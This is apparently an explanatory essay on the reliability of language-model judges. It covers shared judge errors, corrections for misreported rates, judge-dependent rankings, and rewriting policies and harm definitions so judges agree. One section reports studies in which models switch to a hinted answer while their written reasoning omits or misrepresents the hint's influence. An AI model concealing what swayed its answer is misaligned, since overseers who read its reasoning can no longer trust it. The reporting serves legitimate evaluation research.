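Agreement between judges is good evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each judge 90 percent of texts correctly. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 73 percent of the texts, and 99.9 percent of their unanimous verdicts are right.

Now suppose the judges share a misconception that makes all of them wrong about 6 percent of texts, while their other errors remain independent. Each judge is still right 90 percent of the time. The panel looks more reliable because unanimous agreement rises to 89 percent of texts, but the share of unanimous verdicts that are right falls to 93 percent.

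Language models can easily acquire the same misconceptions because their developers train them on overlapping text from the web, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. This may be why the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared so many errors.

In SLR-Eval, the two human reviewers agreed on 763 of the 852 items. If we take their shared verdict as correct, the published agreement rates imply that a single model verdict was wrong on about 42 of those items. The majority of all nine model verdicts was wrong on 32, so the eight extra verdicts removed only about a quarter of the errors. If the three models had made errors independently, a majority vote would have been wrong on only about 7 items, even if each model had repeated its own mistakes every time.

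Some of this excess would occur with any judges, because even judges with nothing else in common tend to make errors on the same hard items. But in all 32 cases the panel refused credit that both people would have given, which suggests that something else contributed. Shared training may be responsible, but so may the shared instructions, which forbade the models to infer anything that an agent hadn't written. Using models from different companies doesn't prevent errors caused by the prompt.

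A majority vote can also discard a reasonable minority verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' instructions listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do harm, as an example of unsafe content. Read literally, the instructions support Haiku's verdict that most of the advice was unsafe, and the five models that outvoted it seem not to have applied that part of them. In one case, Gemini called a prediction of a woman's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, because it lacked a disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

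In Contreras's study, the 25 models also answered questionnaires about their own behavior. Their descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the link with the judges' ratings. The judges and the models they rate may therefore use a similar concept of responsiveness, one that differs from people's. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 25 models and one test that only just reached significance (p = 0.042). If the effect is real, adding more models to the panel wouldn't reveal it, because the new judges would probably use the same concept.

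## What disagreement does to reported results

Readers of an evaluation usually see a rate or a ranking, not the thousands of verdicts behind it. If the verdicts depend on the judge, so does the published figure. Its margin of error normally doesn't account for differences between judges, because it covers only chance differences in which texts were sampled.

### One set of answers, three rates

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers hope to catch problems by reading it. This works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how far the measured rate depends on the judge. The answers came from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), in which 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer, such as a remark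 that a professor had suggested it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three judges then decided whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Judge | Method | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Runs the phrase search, then has three language models vote on cases without a match | 82.6% |
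| Claude Sonnet 4 | Decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The 95 percent interval is 81.9 to 83.3 for the pipeline and 68.8 to 70.6 for Sonnet. The two judges differ by 12.9 percentage points, about seven times the width of the wider interval.

The figure for the phrase search is doubtful because its published rates average about 74.4 percent across the 12 models but about 82 percent across the five kinds of hint, although both sets cover the same cases. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent across both breakdowns, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

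They disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion, such as the professor's. Of 2,034 such cases, both judges found an acknowledgment in 1,095 and neither did in 54. Only the pipeline found one in 883, and only Sonnet in 2. The pipeline therefore said yes to 97.2 percent of the cases and Sonnet to 53.9 percent. They agreed on 1,149 cases, or 56.5 percent, and would have agreed on 53.7 percent by chance, so Cohen's kappa is

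(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

This kappa counts as "slight" agreement on the usual scale, but it is low because Sonnet was much stricter than the pipeline, a difference that McNemar's test also detects (χ² = 877). The pipeline answered yes to nearly every item that Sonnet did. With yes rates this far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 even if the pipeline had answered yes to all of them.

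| Kind of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cases in dispute | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's own earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49.1% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 17.7% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 0.42 |

For hints about the grader, the two judges disagreed about nearly a fifth of the cases, but their rates differ by only 2.9 points because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly canceled out. Young concludes that the choice of judge barely matters for these hints, which is true of the rate. But anyone who used the verdicts to pick out individual answers would get quite different lists from the two judges.

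### Rankings that change with the judge

The abstract of *Lie to Me* reports, based on Sonnet's verdicts, that models were least likely to acknowledge consistency and sycophancy hints. Under the pipeline's verdicts, sycophancy hints would have had the highest acknowledgment rate of the five. The two judges therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether models tend to conceal the influence of sycophancy hints.

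The ranking of the models changes too:

| Model | Pipeline (rank) | Sonnet (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% (3) | 75.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% (5) | 84.9% (2) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% (6) | 73.1% (6) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% (7) | 56.9% (10) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% (8) | 62.8% (8) |
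| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% (10) | 60.9% (9) |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% (11) | 56.3% (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) |

The rank correlation between judges is 0.67. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order depending on the judge, and 11 of those involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. The rest of the ranking is fairly stable, but the judges disagree about which model is the most open.

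Part of this may come from the mix of hints. Each model's rate covers only the cases in which a hint changed that model's answer, and a professor may sway some models more easily than others. Suppose sycophancy hints make up 40 percent of one model's cases and 10 percent of another's, and the rest are hints about the grader. The gap between the judges would then be about 19 points for the first model and 7 for the second, even if both models wrote about each kind of hint the same way. Comparing models separately for each kind of hint would remove this effect.

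### A different judge or a different question

Young attributes the gap to different criteria. The phrase search, which produces most of the pipeline's yes verdicts, looks for any mention of the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the reasoning presents the hint as a reason for the answer. In a typical disputed case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't because the response presents B as an independent conclusion.

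Young calls both readings defensible, and which is better depends on the purpose. If people read the reasoning to learn that someone tried to sway the model, a mention of the hint is enough. If they want to know whether the model is honest about what swayed it, the mention may even mislead them. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim that the hint didn't influence it is probably false.

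The two judges therefore differed in two ways at once, because they were different systems and they applied different predicates. To separate these effects, each judge would have to answer both questions about every case. For sycophancy hints, Young's study supplies two of the four rates:

| | Does the reasoning mention the hint? | Does it give the hint as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 97% | unknown |
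| Claude Sonnet 4 | unknown | 54% |

A phrase search can't answer the second question, so the pipeline's three models would have to judge all the cases. If Sonnet also found mentions in about 97 percent of cases, and the three models found dependence in about 54 percent, the whole gap would come from the predicate. If each judge instead gave the same rate for both questions, the gap would come from the judge. Rodrigues used this kind of design, with three models each labeling the same outputs for mentions and for assertions.

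Stricter criteria can't explain all the disagreement in the published counts. A stricter criterion can only remove yeses, yet Sonnet's was the only yes in 722 cases, 297 of them about metadata. In one example, a model chose the answer "most consistent with the expected format". The phrase search found no keyword, but Sonnet classified the words as an implicit reference to the metadata. Readers of "mentions risk" disagree over the same question, whether a text can mention something it only implies.

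Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A range is informative when several judges apply the same criterion, but here one end measures mention and the other measures dependence, and the values in between measure neither. Separate rates for the two would be clearer. No person labeled any of the cases, so how accurate each judge was by its own criterion is also unknown.

### How many votes to require

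A study that uses a panel of judges must also choose how many of them have to say yes. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for privacy policies that contradict themselves, for example by promising not to sell personal data and elsewhere describing disclosures to advertisers. After automatic screening of 123 companies' policies, three models judged 293 pairs of statements. At least two of the three found a contradiction in 32 pairs, from 15 companies. Requiring all three to agree would leave 12 pairs, from 8 companies. In a collection of 115 policies from 2015, the same requirement would reduce the count from 79 to 49.

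The three judges differed in strictness. Google's model flagged 6.5 percent of the 293 pairs as contradictions, Anthropic's 13.0 percent and OpenAI's 16.4 percent. When all three must agree, the count can't exceed the 19 pairs that Google's model flagged, and it was 12. Requiring only two judges to agree raises it to 32, and the published rates imply that about 60 pairs were flagged by at least one judge. Brackin has no expert labels, so nobody can tell which count is closest to the truth.

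For companies, the range produced by the voting rule is narrower than the sampling error, although Brackin describes it as wider. The voting rule changes the count from 8 to 15 companies, or from 6.5 to 12.2 percent of the collection, while the 95 percent interval around 12.2 percent runs from 7.0 to 19.3 percent. In Young's much larger collection, the choice of judge mattered far more than sampling, but with only 123 companies, both kinds of uncertainty are large.

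Seven months later, Brackin repeated the study with judges from three Chinese developers and replaced two of the three models that had extracted statements from the policies with newer ones. Under the original screening and voting rules, the number of companies with contradictions rose from 15 (12.2 percent) to 16 (13.0 percent). But only 9 of the original 15 companies reappeared, even counting pairs that the first run had screened out. The overall rate was much more stable than the list of companies, and a regulator would act on the list. Some of the turnover may be due to the changes in extraction rather than the new judges.

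### Overcounting what is rare

Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's replies give medical advice, and a judge catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. In 1,000 replies, the judge flags 18 of the 20 that give medical advice and 49 of the 980 that don't. Although 94.9 percent of its verdicts are correct, it reports a rate of 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong.

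In general, let π be the true prevalence, *s* the share of true cases that the judge catches (its *sensitivity*) and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

r = sπ + f(1 − π)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge of this kind overstates low rates and understates high ones. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate π equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 33 percent here. If 80 percent of replies gave medical advice, this judge would report 73 percent.

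The judge's errors also distort comparisons between chatbots. If a second chatbot gives medical advice in 4 percent of its replies, the judge flags 8.4 percent of them. The second chatbot gives medical advice twice as often as the first, but appears to give it only a quarter more often.

Voting can reduce the overcount. If three such judges made independent errors, the reported rate would be 2.7 percent under a majority vote and 1.5 percent if all three had to agree. Language models make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

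A judge that misses most cases creates the opposite problem. If it catches a fifth of the true cases and never flags anything wrongly, it reports a true rate of 10 percent as 2 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of AI agents that handle transactions, warns against inferring much about the true rate when such a judge reports a rate near zero. If we know that the judge catches a fifth of the true cases, a report of no cases in 1,000 limits the true rate to about 1.5 percent. But a judge that always answers no would give the same report, so somebody has to test the judge on cases people have confirmed.

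### Correcting a reported rate

If *s* and *f* are known, the equation for the reported rate can be solved for the true one. Collecting the terms in π gives r = f + (s − f)π, and therefore

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models. For the chatbot, it gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags true cases no more often than other cases.

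Researchers have to estimate *s* and *f* from texts that people have labeled, and for rare properties a small error in *f* can greatly change the corrected rate. If they estimated *f* at 4 percent instead of 5, the corrected rate would be 3.1 percent. At 6 percent it would be 0.8 percent, and at 7 percent it would be negative. Estimating *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labeled texts that lack the property.

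*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labeled 3 of the other 94 as similar. Three errors in 94 give an *f* of 3.2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 percent. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, but it must also assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

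*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the rate more directly. People label a random sample of the same collection, and the researcher adds the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's to the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on everything + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 6.7 percent of 10,000 replies as containing medical advice. In a random sample of 500 of those replies, people find medical advice in 2.2 percent and the judge finds it in 6.8 percent. The judge's figure is 4.6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is 6.7 − 4.6, or 2.1 percent.

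A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's rate and gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

The estimate is the same as before when λ is 1, and the judge has no influence on it when λ is 0. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the chatbot example, the best λ is about 0.27.

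The Rogan-Gladen correction requires *s* and *f* to be the same in the labeled texts and the full collection, but it still works if the property is more common in one than in the other. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between people's labels and the judge's to be the same in both, and Lee and colleagues show that its estimates are wrong when prevalence differs. For example, if half of the labeled replies gave medical advice, the judge would flag 47.5 percent of them, 2.5 points too few. Adding 2.5 points to the 6.7 percent it flags in the full collection gives 9.2 percent, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

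Sometimes human labels give a more precise estimate without a judge. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels for the Rogan-Gladen correction with using them to estimate the rate directly. By their formula, for a very large collection, the corrected estimate in the chatbot example would have over three times the variance of the direct one. If half of the replies gave medical advice, the corrected estimate would have well under half the variance of the direct one. In a test on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, direct estimation was more precise for all seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, correcting GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts was more precise.

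All these methods also treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a procedure for resolving disagreements. For a vague description, the corrected figure therefore estimates what those particular people would have reported. No correction could reconcile Young's rates until somebody decided whether the labels should record mention or dependence.

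### When a judge treats two systems differently

Correcting for a judge's errors is riskier when comparing systems, because the judge may make more errors on one system's texts than on another's. Suppose chatbots A and B both give medical advice in 10 percent of replies. The judge catches 90 percent of these replies from each chatbot, but wrongly flags 5 percent of A's other replies and 10 percent of B's, perhaps because B talks more about health in general. The judge therefore reports 13.5 percent for A and 18 percent for B.

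If the researcher has human labels only for A and uses A's error rates for both, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 10 percent for A, which is right, and (0.18 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 15.3 percent, for B. The correction divides the false difference by J, which increases it from 4.5 points to 5.3. With a J of 0.2, the corrected difference would be five times the raw one.

Prediction-powered inference also fails when it uses A's labels. The judge was 3.5 points too high for A, and subtracting that from its figure for B gives an estimate of 14.5 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that choosing λ to allow for different prevalences doesn't help, because the method then becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction. With λ at 1/J, the estimate for B is again 15.3 percent. A separate random sample of labels for B would solve the problem in this example, because it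 would show that the judge was 8 points too high for B.

Fiedler tested this on questions with known answers, and had Mistral Large judge whether two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered correctly. Gemma's true accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
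| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher. The shared correction more than doubled the error, and the true value lay well outside its interval. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference. Three of the four intervals that Fiedler calculated with it for biology missed the true value, though the intervals share human labels, so the misses may reflect a single unlucky sample.

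Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, as warning signs. In biology, the warning signs were clear. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Failing to detect a difference in error rates is weak evidence that there is none, particularly when the systems are nearly tied.

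### From labels to research findings

Social scientists often use a model's labels to test a hypothesis, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published research, with at least five prompts per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. They then compared each result with the one from human labels of the same texts.

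| Source of labels | Finds a difference when there is none | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk weights the two groups equally, so it is half the sum of the three percentages. GPT-4o and the other large models led to wrong conclusions about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest did little better than random labels. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 to 77 percent on average, depending on the model.

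Some of these reversals are less serious than they sound. A result counts as significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05, so a few changed labels can make it non-significant by moving the *p*-value from 0.04 to 0.06. Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common near this threshold but still substantial far from it. The models are also older than today's best, which probably label more accurately. Better accuracy may not prevent wrong conclusions, though, since some combinations of model and prompt did very well on a task's labels and still led to many of them. A judge can be accurate overall and still make most of its errors on one of the two groups, as happened with chatbot B.

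The researchers found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence about vague descriptions, because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining labels averaged 0.91, so most of the borderline texts were probably gone.

Dishonest researchers could exploit the variation. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. With 90 or more combinations per task, some false findings would occur by chance alone, but even with only the seven best models, 70 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference had at least one false finding. Readers of a paper that reports a single combination can't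 tell how many others the researcher tried. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested.

Statistical corrections that combine a few human labels with many model labels reduced false findings to about the intended 5 percent, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected labels did. This happens because a margin of error that reflects the real uncertainty is often too wide to establish a difference. Using 100 human labels without a model gave false findings about 10 percent of the time, which Baumann and colleagues present as strong protection, but random labels did slightly better because they rarely reveal any difference. The stronger evidence for human labels is that using 1,000 of them alone lowered the overall risk to about 20 percent, less than any method that used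 a model's labels.

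## Rewriting descriptions so that judges agree

When judges disagree, a researcher can look for better judges or rewrite the description. Rewriting can take little effort, and it helps everyone who uses the description afterwards, but the researcher first has to find out which descriptions cause the disagreement.

### Finding the weak wording

One way is to ask a language model how ambiguous each description is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, instead measure how much raters disagree when they apply the description to test cases. They work with policies, such as a university's rules on speech, and the raters judge whether a policy permits each case. The policy's score, called DELTA, is the average over all cases of

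4x(1 − x)

where *x* is the mean verdict on a case, with 1 for permitted and 0 for prohibited. If seven of ten raters think that a policy permits a case, *x* is 0.7 and the case scores 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. Two random verdicts from this pool would conflict 42 percent of the time. The score is twice that figure, so it reaches 1 when raters split evenly.

Each rater answers two questions about a case: whether the policy permits it, and whether the policy prohibits it. Suppose that a school forbids students to use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. A rater may answer no to both questions because the policy doesn't address the case. Dong and colleagues record this as a verdict of 0.5, which lets them split the score in two:

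4x(1 − x) = 4 × average of xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4 × variance of xₖ

Here xₖ is the verdict of rater *k*. The first term measures doubt within raters and the second measures the difference between them. Ten raters can reach 0.84 in quite different ways:

| Ten raters | Mean verdict | Doubt within raters | Difference between raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 say permitted, 3 say prohibited | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
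| 4 say permitted, 6 can't decide | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful because they have different remedies. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chen and Zhang, who added context where individual raters were unsure and had raters deliberate where their perspectives differed. Matching the remedy to the problem reduced both kinds of uncertainty, while using one remedy for every case tended to reduce one kind but worsen the other.

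Recruiting people to test every draft of a policy would be slow, so Dong and colleagues also built an automated version. GPT-5 takes two policies and writes cases that, if possible, comply with one and violate the other. It also invents raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers as each rater. To test this version, the researchers wrote 20 speech policies and collected 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, balanced among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy.

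The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the scores from people. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity, or to imagine how much people would disagree, did much worse. But the correlation is still moderate, and with only 20 policies on one subject, the true figure could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.75. Some raters may also have judged whether the university *should* permit something, which would make a clear policy on a divisive subject look ambiguous.

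In a second test, the researchers wrote some policies that sounded decisive but divided the simulated raters, and others that sounded loose but didn't. The automated version separated the two groups perfectly, while direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers designed the test to defeat direct ratings and defined the right answer as the raters' disagreement, which is what DELTA measures. Direct ratings can work when someone tailors them to the subject. Dong and colleagues report that Hall and Paschal had a model score prediction-market contracts against a checklist for clarity. When traders later disputed one of two contracts but not the other, the model had scored the disputed one as less clear about 75 percent of the time.

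DELTA scores are comparable only between policies that the same raters judged on the same cases, since a policy can look clearer just because its cases were easier. The average score also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across cases. A score of 0.5 may mean that raters split evenly on half of the cases and agreed on the rest, or that about 15 percent of them dissented on every case. Only the first pattern would help an editor find particular clauses to fix, so the scores for individual cases are more useful for rewriting than the average.

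### Rules that models interpret differently

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure disagreement with *entropy*:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, one dissenter gives 0.72 and two give 0.97.

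He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rules for a chatbot's responses. Five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and one about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

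Requiring all five models to agree is demanding. If each model independently gave the less common answer 13 percent of the time, the five would lack consensus on half of the conversations, even though any two of them would agree 77 percent of the time. The two worst rules are still bad by any standard, because five judges tossing coins would lack consensus 94 percent of the time.

A likely reason is that the rules don't apply to most conversations. For example, a response that corrects a spreadsheet formula neither recognizes nor denies a right to equality. One judge may pass it because it does nothing wrong, and another may fail it because the rule requires responses to recognize that right.

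Courts deal with similar problems partly by using established methods of interpretation. For the models, He and colleagues adapted twelve of these methods as instructions, such as reading a rule narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations and the five rules with the most disagreement. Disagreement was usually lower when all the models had the same instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Because the researchers chose the rules on which the models disagreed most without instructions, some improvement was likely after any change to the prompt.

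Narrowing the range of allowed interpretations can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. If eleven interpretations lead to yes and one to no, entropy is 0.41, but keeping only one of each raises it to 1. An instruction can also change the verdict that judges agree on. All five models leaned towards broad readings by default, so telling them to read narrowly would change the results as well as make them more consistent.

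### Rewriting rules automatically

He and colleagues then had a small model rewrite five other rules. In each round, the model saw three conversations that had caused disagreement and proposed ten new versions, and a program kept the one with the lowest entropy. A second method used reinforcement learning and also rewarded small edits. The judges in this experiment were a single model following each of the twelve instructions in turn, so the results don't establish that different models would agree more. Three of the best revisions, shortened here, were:

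| Original: the response must ... | Revised: the response must ... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

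The first revision turns a duty to oppose torture into a ban on condoning it. A pancake recipe neither condones nor opposes torture, so it clearly satisfies the new rule but fails the old one if we read that literally. The revision therefore changes which texts fit the rule, so it isn't a paraphrase. (The paper's discussion describes this change backwards, but its list of revisions is clear.) Seven people checked the revisions, and most found no substantial change in meaning in the ones the researchers selected. They may have compared the intentions behind the rules instead of the texts each rule covers.

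Judges may also agree on the new rule because few ordinary conversations promote torture, so nearly every response satisfies it. Entropy, like percent agreement, has no correction for chance. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a revised rule will match what its author intended.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, instead used human judgments to revise codebooks, the written instructions that annotators follow. A reasoning model rated each text up to sixteen times, and the researchers kept its reasoning only when its rating matched the human rating. Another model condensed this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each point on the scale.

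In the original codebook for rating the complexity of short stories, a 2 meant "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". In the new one, judges first look for characters, events, plot and themes, and a 2 means that the story has few elements, which are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. Claude gave one story a 1 and DeepSeek gave it a 3 under the original wording, but both gave it a 2 under the new wording, as people had.

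Zhang and colleagues tested the codebooks on eight qualities with four models from different companies. Average agreement among the models, measured by intraclass correlation, rose from 0.580 to 0.621, and their average rank correlation with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. But when the models rated how engaging a story is, their agreement with each other fell from 0.883 to 0.810, while their correlation with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. The researchers suggest that the original wording had led the models to share a bias. Differences of this size on one quality may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to choose a wording by agreement among models alone. Where the researchers had individual human ratings, they discarded texts whose ratings varied widely, so the tests also provide little evidence about the most contested texts.

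### Definitions of 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda (2026) went much further in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, writing a long definition for each category of harm. They work for Cisco, which sells software that screens conversations with chatbots. Their definition of harassment has more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior, such as sustained abuse or threats. The rest consists of definitions of these terms, rulings on borderline cases and examples.

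For each conversation, judges decide separately whether the user intends harm and whether harmful material appears. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread in which people harass someone, the summary may contain harmful material even though the user means no harm. With a single question about harassment, each judge would have to decide whether the user's intent or the material itself matters.

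Berlin and Swanda look for gaps in their definitions by having models from different companies judge the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. Berlin and Swanda call the definitions constitutions, but each one is closer to a detailed statute than to a list of principles.

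They then compared three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), all of whom used the full definitions. They judged 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the three verdicts about intent were not unanimous:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
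| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment amounts to about two conversations. The difference for non-violent crime is large, but much of it may be due to how annotators handled piracy. The definition covers piracy, yet only one of the four available annotators flagged it in about 100 cases, such as a request for help downloading a copyrighted film. If that annotator was among the three in the comparison, these cases would make up most of the roughly 118 on which people were not unanimous. If not, the three would have agreed on these cases while misapplying the definition. Berlin and Swanda also found that people tended to choose only one category for a conversation when several applied. They argue that no annotator can keep such long documents in mind. That is plausible, but more training on a few common mistakes might have closed much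 of the gap.

### Where the factor of 57 comes from

Berlin and Swanda's main result is that the long definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. That largest reduction is for one pair of models, one category and one of the two verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about the intent to harass in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations under the short definition and in 0.4 under the long one. The paper reports 30 such comparisons between Opus and five other models. Disagreement fell in all of them, but the median factor was about 5.4 and the smallest was 1.5.

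The counts also depend on how the sample was weighted. For each category, Berlin and Swanda took 200 WildChat conversations that an automatic filter had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, in which suspected harassment makes up 0.88 percent of conversations. A disagreement about an unflagged conversation therefore adds about 1 to the count per 1,000, while one about a flagged conversation adds only 0.04. A count of 0.4 means about nine disagreements among the 200 flagged conversations and none among the others, while a count of 22.9 probably means around 20 among the unflagged ones. The long definition mostly ended disagreements about unflagged conversations, but some about flagged ones remained.

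The counts also have no correction for chance, and a narrower definition leaves less to disagree about. If two judges both say yes to a share *r* of texts and disagree on a share *d*, Cohen's kappa is

1 − d / [2r(1 − r)]

Suppose the two models each flag 50 conversations in 1,000 under the short definition and 1 in 1,000 under the long one. With the published disagreement counts, kappa would be 0.76 for the short definition and 0.80 for the long one. The models would then agree only slightly better about which conversations to flag, even though disagreement fell 57-fold. Disagreement can fall just because a definition excludes more conversations, and a definition that excluded everything would produce none. These flag rates are invented, and with other rates kappa could rise a lot or even fall.

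The harassment definition is narrow. It excludes fiction with no real target and hostility towards an AI system, and judges are to flag a conversation only if every required element is unambiguously present. The first version missed 65 percent of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 cases it missed, 17 were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, and all four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several rounds of revision, the definition still missed 48 percent. A company may have good reasons to accept this, since customers switch off a filter that blocks too many legitimate conversations. But its count of harassment will be lower than a count based on what most people mean by the word.

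The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across the two verdicts and three categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disputes and found that the models had typically cited different but real provisions of the definition, rather than making careless mistakes. In over 20 disputes, for example, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use. Others concerned role-play aimed at real people, or a chatbot's abuse of its user.

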